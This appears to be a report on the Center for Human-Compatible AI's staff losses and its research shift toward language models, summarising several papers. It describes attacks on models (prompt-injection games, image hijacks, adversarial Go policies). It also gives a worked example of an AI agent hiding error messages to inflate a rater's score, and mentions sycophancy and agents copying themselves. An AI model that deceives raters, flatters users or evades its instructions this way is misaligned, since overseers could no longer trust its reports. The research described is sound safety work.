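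Shah now has more influence over how a company builds AI than most academics do. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their team as Google DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. The team helps write the company's safety framework and monitor its AI agents, and it advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. Shah and Farquhar do not mention assistance games by name in describing this work. CHAI helped train one of the field's leading researchers, but that does not mean it spread its own theory.

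Dragan, Critch and the engineers are the main reasons to think CHAI has suffered a real loss. PhD students normally leave, and a center can admit others. A professor who can supervise a dozen students is much harder to replace, and CHAI's newer faculty work on other subjects. In 2020 CHAI's students said that informal contact, including mentoring one another, was more important to their training than courses and formal advising. If so, a smaller intake would mean not only fewer papers but also fewer older students to mentor new ones.

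Dragan's move probably helped safety work at Google DeepMind more than it hurt the field as a whole, but it was a loss for CHAI. It also left more of CHAI's people concentrated in one company, since Shah, Dennis and Emmons went there too, as did Turner, who later resigned. People who work inside a company have a chance to influence it, but they may not succeed. Turner says he opposed Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from within and failed to stop it.

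Russell has given a reason to worry about the move into industry. In the 2020 report he quoted Paul Berg, a biochemist who helped organize the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. Berg urged publicly funded scientists to work out regulation with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

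## The center's papers and the move toward language models

Several of CHAI's former students now work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which build language models, the text-predicting AI systems behind chatbots and many AI agents. CHAI's founding theory predates the success of these systems. The center's publications show that language models became a regular subject there in 2022 and 2023, but mostly in the research groups of Pieter Abbeel and Tom Griffiths, while Russell's program changed much less.

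### The program before ChatGPT

In September 2020, Russell listed 14 headline outputs from the center, none of them about language models. They included books, papers on assistance games, and work on robots that learn from imperfect human instructions. In inverse reward design, for example, a robot treats the goal its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, but this evidence is reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer was thinking of grass and dirt and the robot comes across lava, it goes around, because it can infer little from the written goal about what the designer would want it to do there.

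Russell planned to continue in the same direction. CHAI would work on basic theory, such as how a machine should help a person who is much less capable than it is. It would also study embedded agency, which concerns AI systems whose own computations are part of the world they act on. Such a system might tamper with its sensors to give itself false rewards. CHAI would continue its multi-agent research and rebuild standard methods to work with uncertain objectives.

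OpenAI had released GPT-3, then the largest language model, a few months earlier, but the plans do not mention it. Their closest link to the subject is Russell's plan to analyze how people pass on their preferences through the labels they attach to training data, which later became a central question for chatbots.

The publications in Russell's 2022 report include two early exceptions, both by Dan Hendrycks, then a Berkeley PhD student, and colleagues. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* tested models with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of GPT-3 scored about 44 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which Andrew Critch co-wrote, tested whether models could predict people's ethical judgments about everyday situations. The models had some ability to do so, but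 it was far from complete.

The first of these, by Hendrycks and his colleagues, measured what existing models knew and became one of the most widely used tests of language models. It had little to do with the assistance game, which Russell wanted to replace the way people build AI.

### Counting the papers

CHAI's list of its publications, *Research*, covers 2016 to late 2023. The number of titles containing "language model" or "LLM", including plurals and hyphenated forms, is a simple measure of the change. There are none from 2016 to 2021, five from 2022 and 13 from 2023. The table sorts these entries by the CHAI professor among the authors.

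| CHAI professor among the authors | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieter Abbeel | 2 | 5 |
| Tom Griffiths | 2 | 4 |
| Anca Dragan | 0 | 1 |
| Stuart Russell | 0 | 0 |
| None (students, postdocs and fellows) | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 13 |

The increase is real, but the 13 papers are only about 6 percent of the roughly 215 entries for 2023. Nine of them come from Abbeel's group at Berkeley or Griffiths's at Princeton, and many of these are about making models more useful or comparing them with human minds. CHAI itself filed eight of the 13 under "AI capabilities, uncategorized". One of the eight, *Tree of Thoughts*, which Griffiths co-wrote, improves a model's ability rather than human control over it. It describes a way for a model to explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the bad ones. The method raised GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle from 4 percent to 74 percent.

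Only four or five of the 13 papers are mainly about safety. They include one on a method of searching for inputs that make a model produce harmful text, and one evaluating whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves.

Counting titles also misses relevant work. It leaves out both Hendrycks papers and two 2023 papers that CHAI lists with Russell as a co-author. For *Tensor Trust*, Sam Toyer and colleagues built an online game in which players tried to trick a language model into ignoring its instructions, and collected more than 126,000 attacks. *Image Hijacks* showed that slightly altered pictures could take control of models that read both images and text, with success rates above 80 percent.

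The count is therefore better evidence of a trend than of how much work CHAI did on language models. The list also ends in 2023, so the count can't cover later years.

### The response to ChatGPT

The 2023 report covers the months just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Russell sorted the year's publications into five themes, none of which was language models: assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness (how AI systems stand up to deliberate attack), cooperation among multiple agents, and social impacts. He called ChatGPT a turning point, but he saw it as an opportunity for CHAI to pay more attention to regulation.

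Two working papers in the report deal with the new systems, and Lawrence Chan, a CHAI student, co-wrote both. One found that people are worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next word or word fragment in a text. The other, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argues that training powerful models with human feedback could teach them to deceive their trainers and pursue goals of their own.

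The annual workshop moved further toward language models. The June 2023 meeting had eight subjects, and Russell lists "LLM alignment" first, though the order may mean nothing. The other seven were human value learning, well-founded AI, cooperative AI, robust and trustworthy AI, governance, explainability and interpretability, and human cognition. Most participants came from outside the center, so the program is better evidence of what interested the field than of what CHAI's students were working on. For the 2026 workshop, CHAI was still inviting posters on assistance games, rational agents and formal verification, along with the safety risks of modern AI systems.

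### The Go result

The research Russell featured most prominently in 2023 was about the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained another program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

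The attacker is not good at Go. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo has built. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. People can learn this tactic too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a co-author of the paper, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo.

The flaw has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but it remained vulnerable. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used variations of the same attack.

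The Go study shows that a system can be far better than any human on average and still fail in a way that a beginner would not. Go should be an easy case for a defender, because the rules are fixed and a win is easy to recognize. Russell used the result to argue that every kind of deep learning system, including language models, has severe vulnerabilities, but the study alone can't establish that. *Tensor Trust* and *Image Hijacks* are more direct evidence for language models.

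One of CHAI's 14 headline outputs of 2020 was a paper in which Gleave and colleagues beat simulated robots by making the robots' opponents move strangely. The Go study applied the same idea to a much stronger system.

### Human feedback, Minecraft and asking for help

Three later studies show what became of CHAI's original ideas. Only the first is closely connected to language models, and it is mainly mathematical.

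Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training favors the kind they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, asked what happens when those people see only part of what the AI did.

Suppose an AI agent is installing software. It can skip a risky step, for a result worth 1 to the user, or attempt the step, fail, and hide the error messages, for a result worth −5. A rater who sees a clean log might think there is an 80 percent chance that the step worked, which would be worth 5, and a 20 percent chance that it failed. The rater's estimate is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. Since 3 is more than 1, training rewards the agent for hiding its failure. (The numbers are illustrative, but the paper uses a similar case.)

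A behavior's apparent value to a rater equals its true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. Training picks the behavior with the highest apparent value. If that behavior is truly worse than the best one available, the rater must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best one. The paper calls the first case deceptive inflation. It calls the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up something of real value to make its good work more visible, for example by filling the log with detail the user doesn't want.

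An obvious remedy is to account for what the raters could and couldn't see. Lang and colleagues proved that this is sometimes enough to recover what people want. In other cases, two different sets of preferences would produce the same feedback, so collecting more of it wouldn't distinguish them. Lang and colleagues tested the theory only in small simulated examples, so the paper identifies an incentive to deceive but doesn't measure how often real models deceive people.

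**An assistance game in Minecraft.** Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues including Russell and Dragan, is the strongest evidence that the approach can work on a larger scale. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, too many for the assistant to consider one by one.

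The assistant uses a neural network to predict what the person will do next and which actions will be useful. It then searches through possible moves, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does, while allowing for its uncertainty about the plan. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

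Laidlaw and colleagues present the assistance game as an alternative to the human feedback that companies use to train chatbots, although their study doesn't include a language model. An assistant that is trying to work out a person's goal gains nothing by merely looking helpful. It is unclear whether the method would work for a chatbot. A house in Minecraft is either finished or not, and the researchers could simulate builders to train the assistant. A person who wants advice about a career or a medical problem is much harder to simulate.

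According to CHAI, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), by Mohamad Danesh, Khanh Nguyen, Ben Plaut and Tu Trinh, studies when an AI agent should act alone and when it should ask an expert to take over. The agent trains without the expert and then faces unfamiliar situations. The researchers built a public set of test environments and compared several ways of deciding when to hand over control. The environments simulate tasks for agents rather than conversations with a language model.

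In an earlier paper, the same four researchers used a video game called CoinRun, in which an agent is trained to collect a coin that always lies at the far right of the level. If the coin is somewhere else, the agent often runs to the right anyway, because it has learned the wrong goal. Letting the agent ask for help improved its results, but when it relied on its own internal signals to decide when to ask, it tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. According to CHAI, asking for help mostly works, but current methods have "substantial weaknesses".

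The off-switch result offers no help here, because the agent in CoinRun is confident and wrong.

### A new program or an old theory

One explanation for these papers is that CHAI changed its program once language models became the most important AI systems. Some of its students' work fits this explanation. CHAI's news page describes a study by Henry Papadatos, a visiting student, and Rachel Freedman on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They looked for signs of sycophancy inside the model that scores a chatbot's answers, and penalized answers that showed those signs. The method reduced sycophancy in several openly available models. It repairs an existing system and does not need the assistance game.

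The other explanation, that the center applied its old theory to new systems, better fits the work of Russell and his students. *When Your AIs Deceive You* examines what a machine can learn about people's preferences from imperfect evidence, which was CHAI's question in 2016. Freedman, Russell and others studied how an AI should choose among human teachers who differ in expertise and cost. Freedman and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, a CHAI affiliate, also worked with colleagues on using voting theory to combine feedback from people who disagree. Russell had listed making decisions on behalf of many people as one of CHAI's research goals in 2020.

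Applying the theory to language models is not straightforward, however. The assistance game needs a machine that can estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained several copies of a model that predicts which texts people prefer, and treated disagreement among the copies as a sign of uncertainty. Disagreement was a poor guide to when the predictions were wrong, probably because all the copies came from the same language model and made similar mistakes. Using it to choose which questions to put to people worked no better than choosing at random.

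That negative result matters more to CHAI's program than the number of papers with "language model" in the title, because a model that can't detect when it misunderstands people has no good basis for deciding when to defer to them. *AssistanceZero* shows that the problem can be manageable in a game, but none of these studies solves it for a general-purpose chatbot.

It is unclear how far the balance has shifted since. At the start of December 2026, the items on CHAI's news page were undated, and none was clearly from that year. CHAI's description of itself has changed little. *Our Research* still gives the center's purpose as "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles".

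Russell's views also seem to have stayed much the same. In October 2026 he told the technology publication The Information that perfectly aligning AI with people is impossible, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview. He said he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because people took it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

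Russell was commenting on OpenAI's decision not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of concerns about its alignment. He presented the problem as a predictable result of the standard model. His comment is consistent with the assistance game, though it may sound like a retreat by the founder of a center for human-compatible AI.

InternetUA reports that in the interview Russell criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and called instead for mandatory government certification before a model goes on sale, as with passenger aircraft. Such a rule could apply to any model, however its developer trained it, so it would not depend on companies adopting CHAI's theory.
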